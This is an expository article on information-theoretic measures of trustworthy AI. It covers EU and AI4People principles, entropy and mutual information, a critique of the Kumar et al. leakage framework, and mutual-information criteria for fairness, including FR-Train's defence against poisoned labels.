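# Information-theoretic measures of trustworthy AI: what they capture and what they miss

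## The principles of trustworthy AI and the quantities proposed to measure them

Trustworthy AI usually means artificial intelligence that meets certain ethical and technical requirements. Lists of these requirements differ, but most include fairness, privacy, robustness, transparency and human oversight. Governments, companies and expert committees have described the requirements in ordinary language, usually without a way to measure whether a given system meets them. Some researchers have tried to measure this using information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication. Its two central quantities are entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer is about something, and mutual information, which measures how much that uncertainty falls, on average, when the observer learns something else.

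Information-theoretic measures of trustworthy AI are plausible because several of the requirements concern what one thing reveals about another. A bank whose decisions reveal applicants' sex may be discriminating, and a published statistic that reveals a patient's diagnosis breaches the patient's privacy. Sometimes a developer wants more information to be revealed, as when an explanation should show something about how the model works. It is harder to say whether a single number can stand in for any of these requirements, and the answer depends on the requirement.

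### What the guidelines require

The best-known European list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission appointed. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Under the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an AI system should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements:

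- Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions, and humans should supervise the system, whether by taking part in its decisions, by monitoring it or by keeping command of when it runs at all.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system should be accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: besides data protection, this covers the quality and integrity of the data and legitimate access to them.
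- Transparency: developers should make the system traceable and explain its decisions in a manner that suits the audience, and people should know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible regardless of disability, and involve the people affected.
- Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations, and developers should consider the environment and other living beings.
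- Accountability: someone should answer for the system and its outcomes, outsiders should be able to audit it, and people it harms should have redress.

A few months earlier, *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) had presented a shorter list. It condensed 47 principles from six documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, into five. Four come from medical ethics. Beneficence means promoting well-being, and non-maleficence means avoiding harm, including violations of privacy. Autonomy means that humans keep the power to decide which decisions to delegate to a machine, and can take them back. Justice covers correcting past discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI and preventing new harms to social structures. The paper adds a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility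 ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

### Why developers find little guidance in them

The Expert Group's seven requirements rest on four broader principles that closely match this list: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that this agreement is mostly about words. At least 84 initiatives had published statements of principle by then, and their drafters had to stay abstract to get so many parties to sign up. A commitment to "fair" AI is, in Mittelstadt's phrase, "not specific enough to be action-guiding". Philosophers call fairness and dignity essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can hold incompatible readings of them in good faith. Each reading leads to different requirements for the same system, but the conflict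 surfaces only when a developer has to pick one.

Medicine works from similarly broad principles, but practitioners put them into practice through ethics committees, licensing boards, detailed professional codes and precedents. Mittelstadt finds no comparably tested methods in AI development. The Expert Group tried to help with a checklist that developers and deployers use to assess their own systems. It piloted the list in the second half of 2019 and released the final version in July 2020.

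European law does not yet translate these principles into measurable quantities either. *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act recalls the seven requirements as non-binding principles, which developers should translate into the design and use of AI models "when possible". The technical detail for the Act's binding obligations is to come from harmonised standards, which "translate legal requirements into technical specifications", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The first standard appeared only in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI. It therefore addresses how a company runs its processes, not how much a model may leak or discriminate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, gives late standards as one reason for postponing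 the obligations on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The demand for numerical measures of trustworthiness is old and still unmet. Floridi and colleagues had already recommended "agreed-upon metrics" that would let buyers see a trustworthiness index next to a product's price. In *Information Theoretic Evaluation of Privacy-Leakage, Interpretability, and Transferability for Trustworthy AI*, Kumar, Moser and colleagues (2021) say they propose their own measures because practical guidance is lacking.

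Mittelstadt's argument also applies to these proposals. Turning a principle into a norm, and the norm into a technical requirement, involves a value judgement at each step, and wide agreement on the principle does not justify the later steps. A formula for fairness is one of those later steps, so whoever proposes it must still justify choosing it over another, however precise it is. Some requirements may not admit a formula at all. It is hard to say, for instance, which variable's entropy would measure access to redress. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 183 papers and concluded that engineers can test robustness with established metrics, whereas human-centred requirements often call for ethical, legal and cultural judgement as well.

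### Entropy and mutual information

Let $X$ be something with several possible values, such as the outcome of a loan application, and let $p(x)$ be the probability of the value $x$. The surprise of seeing $x$ is $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits: one bit for an event of probability 1/2, two bits for an event of probability 1/4, nothing for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

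A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result. Entropy is measured in nats instead of bits when the logarithm is natural rather than base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once an observer knows $Y$. One computes the entropy of $X$ separately for each value of $Y$ and weights the results by how often each value occurs:

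$$H(X|Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,H(X|Y=y)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same values:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from $P$ with a code designed for $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ and $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ generally differ, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if an outcome that is possible under $P$ is impossible under $Q$.

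Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about $X$ from learning $Y$. Three expressions for it are equivalent:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X)-H(X|Y) = H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y) = D(P_{XY}\,\|\,P_X\otimes P_Y)$$

Here $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair, $P_{XY}$ is the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, and $P_X\otimes P_Y$ is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. The last expression shows that mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. The middle one shows that it is symmetric, meaning that $Y$ carries as much information about $X$ as $X$ does about $Y$. Correlation coefficients, by contrast, can be zero even when two variables depend strongly on each other.

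Conditional mutual information is the mutual information of $X$ and $Y$ that remains, on average, among cases with the same value of a third variable $Z$:

$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z)-H(X|Y,Z)$$

Conditioning on a third variable can lower or raise the mutual information between two others. Among schoolchildren, shoe size carries information about vocabulary, but most of it disappears when the children are the same age. Two independent fair coin tosses have zero mutual information, but if an observer knows whether they matched, seeing one reveals the other, so the conditional mutual information is one bit. A researcher who proposes to "control for" a variable is therefore making a substantive choice.

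### A loan example

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a lender, who approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women. Let $D$ be the decision and $S$ the applicant's sex.

Overall, the lender approves 60% of applicants, the average of 80% and 40%. The entropy of the decision is

$$H(D) = -0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.971 \text{ bits}$$

Among men the split is 80 to 20, which has an entropy of about 0.722 bits. Among women it is 40 to 60, with an entropy of about 0.971 bits. Since each sex makes up half of the applicants, the conditional entropy is

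$$H(D|S) = 0.5\times 0.722 + 0.5\times 0.971 \approx 0.846 \text{ bits}$$

and the mutual information is the difference:

$$I(D;S) \approx 0.971 - 0.846 \approx 0.125 \text{ bits}$$

The calculation gives the same answer when it starts from uncertainty about the applicant's sex. Before the decision, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Two thirds of approved applicants are men, which leaves 0.918 bits. Three quarters of refused applicants are women, which leaves 0.811 bits. The weighted average is about 0.875 bits, again 0.125 below the original 1 bit.

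One eighth of a bit, though it sounds small, corresponds here to a gap of 40 percentage points in approval rates, which most people would call large. An observer who guesses "man" after every approval and "woman" after every refusal is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% without seeing the decision. Anyone who sets a limit in bits needs to translate it into approval rates or guessing accuracy before deciding whether it is strict.

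### Three properties that matter later

Mutual information is an average. In the loan example, a refusal removes about 0.189 bits of uncertainty about sex and an approval only 0.082, and the 0.125 is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs. Averaging is harmless here, but in privacy it can hide the disclosures that matter. If a data release discloses a yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely, about one randomly chosen person in a thousand and leaves the other entries blank, the average leakage is 0.001 bits per person, but the release reveals a full bit about the person whose entry is filled in.

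Mutual information also stays the same under invertible relabelling, meaning any one-to-one renaming of either variable's values, so recording income in cents instead of euros does not change it. For the same reason, it does not show which group is worse off. A lender who approves 40% of men and 80% of women also scores 0.125 bits. Mutual information does not show the kind of disparity either. A lender who approves 23% of men and no women scores 0.126 bits, almost the same as the lender in the example. Encryption with a fixed key is also an invertible relabelling, so an encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, even though a reader without the key cannot understand it.

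Finally, mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality. If $Z$ results from processing $Y$, with no other access to $X$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

No computation on the lender's decisions can yield more than 0.125 bits of information about sex, provided it has no other access to that information. This is the most useful of the three properties for anyone who wants assurances, because it covers methods that no analyst or attacker has thought of yet. Somebody who combines the decision with the applicant's first name has a second source of information, so the limit does not apply to the combination.

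### Penalty, guarantee, audit

A developer can use such a number as a penalty in training. The model then learns to minimise its prediction error plus a multiple of the unwanted information:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\, I(D;S)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for each bit removed. Training has to evaluate and differentiate the penalty at every step, which usually requires an approximation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) works through an example that aims to make the outputs of two models independent of each other. Replacing each model with a linear approximation makes the outputs jointly Gaussian, and the entropy of a Gaussian has an exact formula. For scalar outputs with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$, which training can push towards zero. The developer has to redo the approximation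 after every update of the models, and the outputs are independent only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. A penalty also doesn't guarantee a limit on the information the finished model retains, so the model may keep more than the developer wanted.

A constraint with a guarantee works differently. The designer builds the system so that the information cannot exceed a known limit, and proves it. *TADP-RME* (2026), a proposal for protecting data with random noise, includes a simple proof of this type. The mechanism adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the $d$ numbers in a record $X$ and then applies a fixed transformation to produce the output $Z$. A standard result about noisy channels limits the information that survives the noise, and the data-processing inequality carries the limit through the transformation:

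$$I(X;Z) \le \frac{d}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{\mathbb{E}\|X\|^2}{d\,\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is half a bit per number if the noise has the same variance as the data, and about 0.07 bits if it has ten times the variance. The guarantee holds however the output is processed afterwards, but it may be too weak to be useful. For a record of 1,000 numbers, even the stronger noise allows up to 69 bits, and 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion.

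The remaining use is auditing a finished model. Auditability is part of the Expert Group's accountability requirement, and Floridi and colleagues asked for auditing mechanisms that would detect unfair bias. An auditor doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. The auditor can collect its outputs together with the attribute in question and estimate the mutual information from that sample, much as Kumar and colleagues replace averages over an unknown distribution with averages over the available data. The result describes the model on that population and can change if the applicants change. Reusing the developer's own penalty as the test is risky, because training may have lowered the approximation without lowering the information itself. If an estimate can only be too low, a high value is good evidence of a leak, but a low value doesn't show that there is none.

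## A framework that expresses the principles as information leakage

Kumar, Moser, Fischer and Freudenthaler have tried to cover several principles of trustworthy AI with a single formula. They posted their framework as a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version, *An Information Theoretic Approach to Privacy-Preserving Interpretable and Transferable Learning*, in the journal *Algorithms* in 2023. They treat privacy, interpretability and the reuse of a model on new data as depending on how well somebody can recover one thing from another. An attacker tries to recover private data from a release, and a user tries to recover something understandable from numbers that mean little on their own. If one formula covers both, a single algorithm can score them, and a developer can see how much of one property they must give up to gain more of another.

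### From five principles to three measures

Kumar and colleagues begin with the five principles of Floridi and colleagues, list seven technical issues that make those principles hard to achieve, and match each issue with a remedy. One remedy is transfer learning, which applies what a model learned from one dataset (the source) to another (the target). Another is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The last column of the table shows which remedies come with a measure.

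| Principle | Issues | Remedy | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | 2 | Transfer learning and federated learning | Transferability |
| Non-maleficence | 2 | Release of data in a form that protects privacy | Privacy leakage |
| Autonomy | 1 | Models with estimates of their own uncertainty, so that users can decide how much to delegate | None |
| Justice | 1 | Federated learning | None |
| Explicability | 1 | Interpretable models | Interpretability |

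The framework is weakest on justice. Federated learning may spread the benefits of AI, since an organisation with little data gets a better model. But Floridi and colleagues also count correcting past discrimination as part of justice, and federated learning does not do this. No definition or experiment in the framework involves a group attribute such as sex, although other researchers had already measured unfairness as the mutual information between a model's decisions and such an attribute. Kumar and colleagues also leave federated learning to future work. On autonomy, their models produce error estimates, but no experiment tests whether these help people decide what to delegate.

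### One formula for all three

Let $t$ be the thing somebody might want to recover, and let $x = f(t)$ be what they see. Kumar and colleagues define the information leakage of the mapping $f$ as

$$IL_f = I(t;x) - H(t)$$

The three measures differ only in what $t$ and $x$ stand for:

- For privacy leakage, $t$ is the private data and $x$ is the noisy version that the owner releases or uses for training.
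- For interpretability, $t$ is a set of "interpretable parameters", meaning quantities that a person can understand, and $x$ is again the noisy data.
- For transferability, the source model and the target model each process the same target example. The source model's output is $t$ and the target model's output is $x$.

A low score is good for privacy, and a high score is good for the other two. Kumar and colleagues justify the subtraction by pointing out that $H(t)$ doesn't depend on the mapping, so it doesn't affect which of two mappings leaks more.

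Since $I(t;x) = H(t) - H(t|x)$, the formula reduces to

$$IL_f = -H(t|x)$$

The score is therefore the negative of the uncertainty about $t$ that remains after seeing $x$. If $t$ takes discrete values, such as yes and no, the score runs from $-H(t)$, when $x$ reveals nothing about $t$, to 0, when $x$ reveals everything. But the framework treats pixel brightness and heart rate as continuous quantities, for which the scale has no fixed end.

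### Why the score depends on the units

For a continuous variable, entropy uses a probability density $p(t)$ in place of probabilities:

$$h(t) = -\int p(t)\,\ln p(t)\,dt$$

This is differential entropy. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative, because a density can exceed 1, and its value depends on the unit of $t$, because a density is a probability per unit of $t$.

Suppose the private variable is the interval between two heartbeats. Before the release, an attacker can guess it with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.1 seconds. Afterwards, the error is 0.05 seconds. A Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ has a differential entropy of $\ln(s\sqrt{2\pi e})$, or about $\ln s + 1.42$ nats. The leakage score is therefore

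$$-\ln 0.05 - 1.42 \approx +1.58 \text{ nats}$$

Now record the same interval in milliseconds. The error becomes 50, and the score becomes

$$-\ln 50 - 1.42 \approx -5.33 \text{ nats}$$

The score has dropped by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$ nats and changed sign, although the attacker and the release are the same. For a record of 217 intervals, the drop would be about 1,499 nats. The mutual information is $\ln(0.1/0.05) \approx 0.69$ nats (exactly one bit) in either unit, but subtracting $H(t)$ makes the score depend on the unit.

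Comparisons of two releases of the same data in the same units still work, because the offset cancels. But a negative score doesn't mean a release is safe, leakage scores for a hospital's data and a bank's aren't comparable, and a regulator couldn't set a general limit on this scale. A developer also can't weigh the privacy score directly against the interpretability score, since each has its own offset.

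Transferability has a further problem because its $H(t)$ isn't constant. Here $t$ is the source model's output, which changes when the owner adds more noise to the training data. A source model that returns the same output for every input transfers nothing, but no uncertainty about its output remains, so its transferability score is infinitely high.

### How the algorithm estimates the score

Computing $H(t|x)$ requires the distribution of $t$ given $x$, which nobody knows for images or heartbeats. Kumar and colleagues fit a regression model instead. It compares $x$ with at most 1,000 reference points, and predicts each component of $t$ as a weighted sum of the resulting similarities $G(x)$ plus Gaussian noise:

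$$t_k = G(x)\,\theta_k + e_k$$

The starting weights come from a "membership mapping", a regression technique from fuzzy set theory that the group developed as an alternative to deep neural networks. The model treats the weights $\theta$ and the precision of the noise $\gamma$ as uncertain. For any distribution $q$ over them,

$$\ln p(t|x) = \mathcal{L}(q,t,x) + D\big(q(\theta,\gamma)\,\|\,p(\theta,\gamma|t,x)\big)$$

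The divergence $D$ is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ can't exceed $\ln p(t|x)$, and its average over the data is a lower bound on the leakage score. The algorithm adjusts $q$ to raise this bound as far as it can. If the weights and the noise precision are independent under $q$, each adjustment has an explicit formula, and the algorithm repeats the adjustments until the values settle. Subtracting $H(t)$ is probably a practical choice, because the bound on $-H(t|x)$ comes directly from the fitted model, whereas the mutual information would require a separate estimate of $H(t)$.

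The procedure also gives the developer a usable model. When $t$ is private data, the fitted regression simulates an attacker who guesses that data from the release. But a lower bound can miss a privacy leak. In practice, the result may not even be a true lower bound, because the algorithm fits the model and computes the averages on the same sample, and overfitting can raise the result.

Kumar and colleagues checked the method on artificial data for which they could calculate the exact answer. They drew ten independent Gaussian numbers with variance 5, added Gaussian noise with a variance between 1 and 15, and estimated the leakage from 1,000 samples at each noise level. The exact score falls from about −13.3 nats with the weakest noise to −20.8 with the strongest, as mutual information falls from 9.0 to 1.4 nats. The estimates stayed close to the exact curve. This was an easy case, because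 $t$ and $x$ were linearly related with Gaussian noise, as the regression assumes. The images in the main experiment have 784 dimensions, and no comparable check exists for them.

### Handwritten digits

In all three experiments, a hypothetical data owner wants to help another party build a classifier without exposing private records. The owner adds noise to labelled source data and trains a classifier on the noisy data. The other party has target data with few labels.

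*Differentially Private Transferrable Deep Learning with Membership-Mappings* (Kumar, 2021) describes the noise and the classifiers in detail. A parameter $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the noise, with smaller values adding more. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of about 14, while pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The noise provides differential privacy, a worst-case guarantee about what outputs reveal, but only for a change to one pixel, not to a whole image. The classifier has a separate autoencoder for each class. Each autoencoder compresses the input and reconstructs it, and the classifier picks the class whose autoencoder does so most accurately. The combined classifier can reconstruct an example in three ways for each class: through the target autoencoder, through the source autoencoder, or through the source autoencoder followed by a learned conversion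 from source to target. It picks the class that gives the lowest error by any of these routes.

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Kumar and colleagues used the 60,000 training images as the source and 9,000 test images, of which only ten per digit were labelled, as the target. They tested on the remaining 1,000 images and tried six noise levels, from $\epsilon = 0.1$ to $\epsilon = 10$. The pixels were the private data, and the class labels served as the interpretable parameters because MNIST has no other quantities that a person could interpret.

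| | Lowest leakage | Highest interpretability and transferability |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy leakage | −50.72 | 362.83 |
| Interpretability | −2.14 | 5.44 |
| Transferability | −664.52 | 451.93 |
| Accuracy, source classifier | 17.6% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy, combined classifier | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The difference between the two leakage scores is meaningful because both scores concern the same pixels in the same units. It suggests that the less noisy release carries about 414 nats, or 597 bits, more information about each image. The individual scores, −50.72 and 362.83, cannot be read as amounts of information in this way.

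The framework's interpretability score largely measures the same thing as accuracy. A release scores well if the label is easy to predict from it, which also makes a classifier accurate, so Kumar and colleagues expected the two to correlate. A high score doesn't help a user understand why the classifier mistook a 7 for a 1.

The interpretability scores also cannot be correct for discrete labels. Ten classes of equal size have an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, so the true score must lie between −2.30 and 0, but the highest reported score is 5.44. The estimator treats the label as ten continuous numbers with Gaussian errors, so the score can grow without limit as the errors shrink. Under this estimator, a model that learned nothing and always predicted the class frequencies would score about −2.15. Relative to that baseline, the best release would carry 7.59 nats about the label, more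 than three times the label's entropy. The score under the strongest noise, −2.14, almost equals the baseline, so the estimator found very little information about the digits in those released images.

Changes in $H(t)$ appear to affect the transferability scores. Spread over 784 outputs, −664.52 nats corresponds to a remaining standard deviation of about 0.56 per output. The original pixels lie between 0 and 1, and numbers in that range can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. The source model trained on noisy images probably produced widely scattered outputs, and at least part of the low score reflects that scatter.

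### Photographs of objects

The second experiment used Office+Caltech256, which contains images in ten categories from four domains: Amazon product photos, webcam images, digital SLR photos, and Caltech256. Each domain served as the source with each of the others as the target, giving 12 transfer tasks, and Kumar and colleagues repeated each task on 20 random splits. The source had 20 labelled images per category when it was Amazon and eight otherwise, and the target had three labelled images per category. The private data were 100 features computed from each image, and the labels again served as the interpretable parameters.

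For each task, Kumar and colleagues trained models at $\epsilon$ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and used their measures to choose among them. The models with the highest transferability beat four or five earlier methods that had no privacy protection in six of the 12 tasks. On transfer from Caltech256 to Amazon, for example, they reached 92.6%, against 89.7% for the best competitor. But on transfer from the SLR camera to the webcam, they reached 89.0%, against 95.5% for the best competitor.

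Matching methods that add no noise is a respectable result, but it is weak evidence that the measures are useful. In his companion paper, Kumar ran the same 12 tasks with $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.1 and did not use a measure to select models. The average accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 88.1% for the models selected using the transferability score. The features and random splits may differ between the papers, so the small gap is not meaningful, but there is no sign that using the score led to better models.

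The privacy protection is also incomplete. Kumar and colleagues reduced 4,096 features to 100 with a projection they computed from the Amazon images. In the three tasks where Amazon is the source, the projection depends on the private data, but they added no noise to it.

### Stress and heartbeats

The third experiment comes closest to a real application. It uses the intervals between heartbeats of people whose stress the researchers had assessed. Each record contains 217 consecutive intervals, about three minutes, and the task is to tell stress from no stress. The private data are heart rates. The interpretable parameters, previously just labels, are now six ratings from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire in which people score their mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100.

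Kumar and colleagues picked one person at random as the source and treated 48 others as separate targets, with labels for half of each target's records. They trained models at ten noise levels, including no noise. In the models with the least leakage, the median scores were −3.74 for leakage, 3.47 for interpretability and 291.84 for transferability. In the models with the highest interpretability, the medians were 0.43, 23.92 and 773.36.

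A data owner can interpret these scores once the units are known. If the private variable is a single heart rate in beats per minute, a leakage of −3.74 means the simulated attacker's estimate is off by about 10 beats per minute, and a leakage of 0.43 means it is off by about 0.16. If the heart rate were measured in beats per second, the same two releases would score 0.35 and 4.52.

The units of the stress ratings are unclear. On the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 100, an interpretability of 23.92 would imply a typical error of 0.0045 points on each rating, which is hard to believe. If the researchers first divided the ratings by 100, the error would be a plausible 0.45 points on the original scale, and the lower score of 3.47 would correspond to about 14 points. The article doesn't mention such a step, so a reader can't tell whether the model estimates stress ratings well or badly.

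### Where the accuracy comes from

Kumar and colleagues highlight that the combined classifier stays accurate when the noise is strong. On MNIST, at the lowest leakage, its accuracy was 95.1%, while the source classifier's was 17.6%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. In the stress experiment, median accuracy was 96.5% for the combined classifier and 34.1% for the source classifier, which is worse than a coin toss. The source classifier's median rose only to 36.0% in the models with the highest interpretability, so the noise can't be the main cause of its low accuracy. The cause is probably that one person's heartbeats are a poor guide to another person's stress.

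If the source classifier is this poor, the accuracy probably comes from the target data, which had no added noise. Kumar explains that the target data need no protection because no information flows from them back to the source. That makes sense for the owner of the source data. But a classifier that ignored the private data would leak nothing about them, so good accuracy at low leakage may only show that the combined classifier hardly uses them.

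Several results in the companion paper support this reading. When Kumar transferred from MNIST to USPS, another set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 92.23% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, 92.28% at $\epsilon = 1$ and 92.37% without noise, so removing the noise from the source data made almost no difference. Adding target labels had a large effect in the opposite direction, from USPS to MNIST, where accuracy rose from 92.29% with 100 labelled target images to 97.99% with 500.

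The object photographs allow a more direct comparison, because Kumar also trained a simple linear classifier on only the labelled target images, a baseline that the framework's own article omits. The baseline beat the framework's models in three of the 12 tasks and trailed them by roughly two to nine percentage points in the other nine. The framework's lead in those nine could come from the source data, but it could equally come from the unlabelled target images, which the framework uses and the baseline doesn't. Separating the two explanations would require running the framework's own classifier without the source data.

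The stress experiment also counts against the transferability measure. The measure's median rose from 291.84 to 773.36 while the source classifier remained worse than chance on the target, so the higher score did not reflect knowledge that helped to detect stress.

### What remains, and whether it was first

The framework is still useful to a data owner because it estimates leakage from samples alone, without requiring knowledge of the data's distribution. An owner choosing a noise level can compare the scores at several levels and run the simulated attacker to see what it recovers. The owner has to do this because the algorithm needs both the private records and the released ones. Reporting the score relative to the score of a release with no information would remove the dependence on units and recover mutual information, at least for truly continuous variables.

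In the 2021 preprint, Kumar and colleagues called their work the first unified approach to trustworthy AI based on information theory. That was too broad. A year earlier, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, had treated two of the principles with one method. They convert data $X$ into a new representation $Y$ that should hide a sensitive attribute $S$. For privacy, training minimises

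$$I(X;Y) - \gamma\, I(X;Y|S)$$

and for fairness in predicting an outcome $T$, it minimises

$$I(X;Y) - \beta\, I(T;Y|S)$$

The first term compresses the data. The second rewards information about the data, or about the outcome, that the sensitive attribute doesn't supply. The weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two terms. FR-Train, another method from 2020, used mutual information to address fairness and robustness together.

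Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also measured leakage as plain mutual information, so a score of zero means no leakage. They tested the privacy version on 45,222 records from the 1994 US census, with sex as the attribute to hide. The estimated $I(S;Y)$ was between 0.01 and 0.08, compared with 0.28 to 0.63 for two earlier methods. Attackers using a random forest, a common type of classifier, guessed the person's sex correctly 60% to 64% of the time, less than the 67% they would have got by always guessing the more common sex. With the earlier methods, they were right 79% to 95% of the time.

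In the 2023 article, Kumar and colleagues claim to be first only in "privacy-preserving interpretable and transferable learning". This narrower claim may well be correct, since the 2020 methods addressed neither interpretability nor transfer. Other research groups don't appear to have adopted the framework or published criticism of it.

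## Fairness as low mutual information between decisions and group

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues measured how much information a transformed record contains about a person's sex. Other researchers apply the same measure to decisions. In the loan example, approvals and refusals carried 0.125 bits of information about the applicant's sex. Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether the men and women would have repaid equally often, so researchers use three versions of the measure.

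### Three criteria

Let $\hat Y$ be the model's prediction or decision, $Y$ the true outcome (such as whether the applicant would repay), and $Z$ the group attribute. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, express the three standard criteria of group fairness in these terms:

- Independence, $I(\hat Y;Z)=0$: the lender approves men and women at the same rate. Many papers call this demographic parity.
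- Separation, $I(\hat Y;Z|Y)=0$: among applicants who would repay, the lender approves men and women at the same rate, and likewise among those who would default. For yes-or-no predictions, this is the same as "equalized odds".
- Sufficiency, $I(Y;Z|\hat Y)=0$: approved men and approved women repay at the same rate, and refused men and refused women would have done so too.

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, use a toy example with five men and five women, of whom four men and two women would repay. A lender who approves exactly those six people makes no mistakes, but approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women, as in the loan example. Suppose another lender approves three men and three women, making as few mistakes as possible. That lender refuses one man who would repay and approves one woman who would not. The three quantities, in bits, are:

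| | Approves exactly those who would repay | Approves three men and three women |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, $I(\hat Y;Z)$ | 0.125 | 0 |
| Separation, $I(\hat Y;Z\mid Y)$ | 0 | 0.115 |
| Sufficiency, $I(Y;Z\mid\hat Y)$ | 0 | 0.239 |

The second lender equalises approval rates by treating men and women differently even when they have the same prospects. When the groups repay at different rates, no decision rule can bring all three quantities to zero, so somebody has to choose among them.

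### Guessing the group from the prediction

To calculate $I(\hat Y;Z)$ directly, one needs the probability of each group given each prediction. A common substitute is a second model, called a discriminator, that sees only the prediction and guesses the group. It assigns a probability $q(z|\hat y)$ to each group and earns a higher score the more probability it gives to the correct one. Roh and colleagues prove that the best possible score yields the mutual information:

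$$I(\hat Y;Z) = \max_q\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Z|\hat Y)\big] + H(Z)$$

The average log probability is highest when $q$ matches the true probabilities, and it then equals $-H(Z|\hat Y)$. Adding $H(Z)$ gives the mutual information. Any other discriminator underestimates the mutual information by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and its own.

In the loan example, the best discriminator gives "man" a probability of 2/3 after an approval and 1/4 after a refusal, which leads to the same 0.125 bits as the direct calculation. A discriminator that always answers 50% produces an estimate of zero. An overconfident one, which gives 90% to "man" after every approval and 90% to "woman" after every refusal, produces an estimate of −0.10 bits, even though the group it favours is correct 70% of the time. So a poor discriminator makes the decisions look fairer than they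 are. For this reason, *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2019) treats such an estimate as a guaranteed upper limit on unfairness only if the discriminator is optimal.

Steinberg and colleagues use the same idea to audit finished systems, including those that set prices or credit limits. To measure separation, they train one classifier to guess the group from the true outcome and another to guess it from both the outcome and the prediction. The second classifier's improvement in average log probability over the first is an estimate of $I(\hat Y;Z|Y)$. In one simulation, predictions were noisier for one group than for the other, and the separation measure was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measures that compare only the groups' averages can miss this difference in noise.

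### FR-Train and poisoned labels

Roh and colleagues designed FR-Train for training data that somebody may have tampered with. Ordinary fairness methods can do badly on such data because they treat the damage as one more bias to correct. In their toy example, changing two men's labels from "repays" to "defaults" lowers an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 100% to 90%, but it lowers the accuracy of a classifier with equal approval rates from 80% to 60%.

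FR-Train trains a classifier against two discriminators. The fairness discriminator guesses the group from the prediction, as above. The robustness discriminator sees a person's features, group and label, and guesses where the label came from: either the classifier predicted it for a training record, or it belongs to a small set of clean validation data. If $V$ stands for the source, this discriminator's best score gives the mutual information between $V$ and the whole record, which is zero when the two sources look alike. The classifier minimises

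$$L_1 + \lambda_1 L_2 + \lambda_2 L_3$$

where $L_1$ is the prediction error, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the two estimates of mutual information, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their importance. Roh and colleagues also use the robustness discriminator's output to give suspicious training records less weight.

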